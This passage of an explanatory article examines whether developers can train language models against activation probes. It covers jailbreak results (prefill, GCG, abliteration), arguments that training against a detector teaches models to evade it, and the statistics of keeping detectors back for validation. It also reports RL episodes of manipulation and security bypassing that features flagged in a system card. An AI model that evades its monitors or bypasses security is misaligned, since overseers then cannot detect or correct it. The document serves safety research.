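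Attackers use whatever works, so the highest figure in each row matters most. That figure is 0.59 for the Llama model with its refusals intact and 0.07 for the one trained against 16 updated probes. Most of this difference comes from the prefill attack, and it appears to reflect a real difference in behaviour. Conventional safety training seems to act largely on the first few words of an answer, so a model tends to continue an answer that already begins with agreement. The probe training penalised activations throughout the answer, which may be why prefilling the first words had so little effect.

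Neither attack was adapted to the defence. Both aimed for the same opening phrase on every model, but models trained against probes often produce such an opening and then nothing usable, so the GCG search could succeed without helping the attacker. An adaptive attack would aim for the usable content instead. The experimenters acknowledge that their attacks cannot establish security for this reason, and cite earlier work in which attacks designed against such defences succeeded.

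The study's tampering test also gives reason for caution. The four models trained against rebuilt probes also did well on the jailbreaks, with no score above 0.27. But abliteration raised harmfulness by 0.18 to 0.22 in three of them, while it hardly changed the models trained against continuously updated probes.

More fundamentally, every figure in the table describes what a model wrote. Nobody checked whether a probe would have raised an alarm, so even very low figures cannot support the claim that users are unable to evade a detector.

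These results support the claim about training only in part. The low scores in the rows with updated probes mean the model had less harmful behaviour left to hide. The high scores in the frozen rows reveal the failure, since the model still behaved harmfully after the probe loss had fallen to zero. An evaluator would still need probe scores recorded while the model wrote the harmful answers that remained after successful training, because the study's refitted AUROCs come from other texts. The attacked answers could not have provided much evidence either, because an average score of 0.07 over 40 requests is equivalent to about three fully harmful answers.

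### Whether to keep detectors out of training

Some people in AI safety think developers should never train against a detector at all. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that a developer may train on a model's final output, but never on the tool used to analyse how the model produced that output. The developer relies on that tool to detect misbehaviour, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it.

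Alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2022. Training against a detector of bad thoughts pushes a model partly towards better thoughts and partly towards bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), which surveys the debate, notes that John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, extends this argument to outputs, because rewarding answers that look good to a human judge also rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

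Wentworth's position is consistent, but it would rule out most of the safety training companies do today. Nanda also starts from the observation that all training optimises some stand-in for what the developer wants, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He sees no reason in principle to allow this for outputs and forbid it for activations, and he thinks experiments should settle the question.

A more modest proposal is to reserve at least one detector for a final test. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, illustrates the advantage. Suppose that 10% of a company's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that actually has the goals its developers want, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass. If the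 company discards every model that fails and tries another idea at random, the model it ends up with has a 50% chance of being aligned.

If the company instead trains each model to pass, and passing without becoming aligned is easy, nearly every model will pass. The chance of alignment then stays at about 10%.

The 50% follows from the numbers, but the 10% is a guess about how training behaves, as MacDermott acknowledges. The September study's runs with frozen probes fit this guess fairly well. Its runs with updated probes also changed the behaviour, and they do not fit the guess.

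Holding a test back also means that the company should expect to train five or six models before it can release one, because only 18 in 100 pass. If the company learns from its failures, it no longer chooses training ideas at random, and over many rounds its choices will start to fit the test. MacDermott grants this but expects much less of it than from training on the test directly. One commenter objected that training ideas may mostly succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one gains little.

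A second test helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. With two independent tests of the same quality, about 8.1 aligned models and only 0.9 misaligned ones out of 100 models pass both, so a model that passes has a 90% chance of being aligned. If the two tests always agree, the chance stays at 50%. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that the central condition for using activations in training is that some measures uncorrelated with those used in training remain available for validation. Two detectors can be correlated because they have the same blind spots from the start or because training against one degrades the other, and the post acknowledges that neither is easy to measure. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, similarly argues that some measures are better kept in reserve and others better used in training.

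Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) describes a different condition. Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thinks that people have something like a detector in their own reward system, since just believing that a distant friend is suffering feels bad. On his account, this doesn't directly teach people to hide the belief from themselves, because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. The reward changes what a person wants, while predictions about the world train the beliefs that the detector reads.

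A language model has no such separation, because the reward can change any of its weights, including those that produce the activations a probe reads. Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky that the straightforward version is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. He later weakened his claim even for the brain-like design. If the system happens to find a form of deception that doesn't set off the alarm, the reward will still make it more common.

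Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) is more hopeful about language models. Goodfire runs the reward probe on a frozen copy of the model, which achieves some of the separation Byrnes wants. The essay also warns about working against gradient descent. In its example, a model learns from maths solutions written in pirate slang. If the developer deletes the "pirate" direction from each update, the model will find another way to represent the slang.

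Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, so that the test remains an independent check. Training needs tools light enough to run constantly, but a final audit happens only once, so it can use slower, more powerful ones. Goodfire acknowledges that the idea is untested and that the tools can only differ so much, since the most successful ones share assumptions about how models represent things.

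### Which results bear on the dispute

An experiment could settle part of this by training a model against one detector, finding the misbehaviour that remains, and measuring how well other detectors still catch it. It would also need a comparison run without the detector, because ordinary training can ruin a probe by itself. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiment, the deception probes failed even when no probe contributed to the reward, and adding a probe penalty did not increase the drift. Keeping a detector out of training, as Mowshowitz asks, is therefore not enough to keep it accurate.

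By contrast, Wong and colleagues found that a probe penalty lowered the probe's scores on identical text, while screening out flagged answers without a penalty did not. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* suggests that results may differ because of how hard it is to earn the reward honestly. A model that can easily earn a high reward honestly has little to gain from evasion. In Taufeeque and colleagues' four models, stronger detector and KL penalties both made honest behaviour more likely. Experiments have found more evasion in the activations when the reward requires the behaviour that the probe detects.

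The evidence from held-out and refitted probes, in the September study and in Wehner and Fritz's, supports the case for allowing some training on activations. But the training runs were short, and the probes used for checking resembled the ones used in training. Goodfire's proposal depends on whether training against a probe would also break quite different tools, such as activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations), and Nanda says he doesn't know whether it would.

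Mowshowitz worries about losing the means of noticing misbehaviour, and jailbreak results mostly don't address this because a harmfulness score doesn't measure whether probes still work. A model could resist every known jailbreak after training had made all its probes useless, or fall for the simplest one while every probe still worked. Jailbreaks can still help by drawing out harmful answers on which to test the detectors that the developer kept back.

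How much a developer would lose by spoiling a detector also depends on how well the detector worked. Nanda doesn't trust any existing lie detector and thinks it is unsettled whether tools that read activations work as a final test. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gave such tools to AI agents that had to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. These agents did no better than agents that had only read the transcript. Neuron readings did help in Shone and Dunlap's audits, which looked for behaviour that fine-tuning had planted and that might never appear in a transcript. That task is closer to the purpose of a final test.

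### What developers disclose

Companies have begun to describe these tools in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes experiments that use activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and other methods as practical tools in its alignment assessment. Nanda, writing in February 2026, judged such uses experimental and thought the cards' conclusions did not depend on them.

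Anthropic has also used activations to monitor training as it happens. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, an automated system flagged reinforcement learning transcripts in which the activity of particular features was in the top 1%. The flagged transcripts included episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security measures.

Neither description is a commitment to keep the tools out of training. As with Goodfire's monitors, a tool used only to monitor training still shapes the model if the developer removes flagged transcripts or repairs flagged tasks. An outsider who wants to rely on the audit would have to know what the developer did with those transcripts.

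A developer also needs a way to check that it has kept its commitment. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic accidentally put training pressure, more than once, on the chain of thought in which a model reasons before it answers, which it had meant to leave alone. Redwood Research warns that a developer can do this by accident to many properties it intended to hold out, and can then be badly misled by its own evaluations. The same could happen to a probe, for example if someone uses its scores to filter training data without knowing that another team had reserved it for the final audit.
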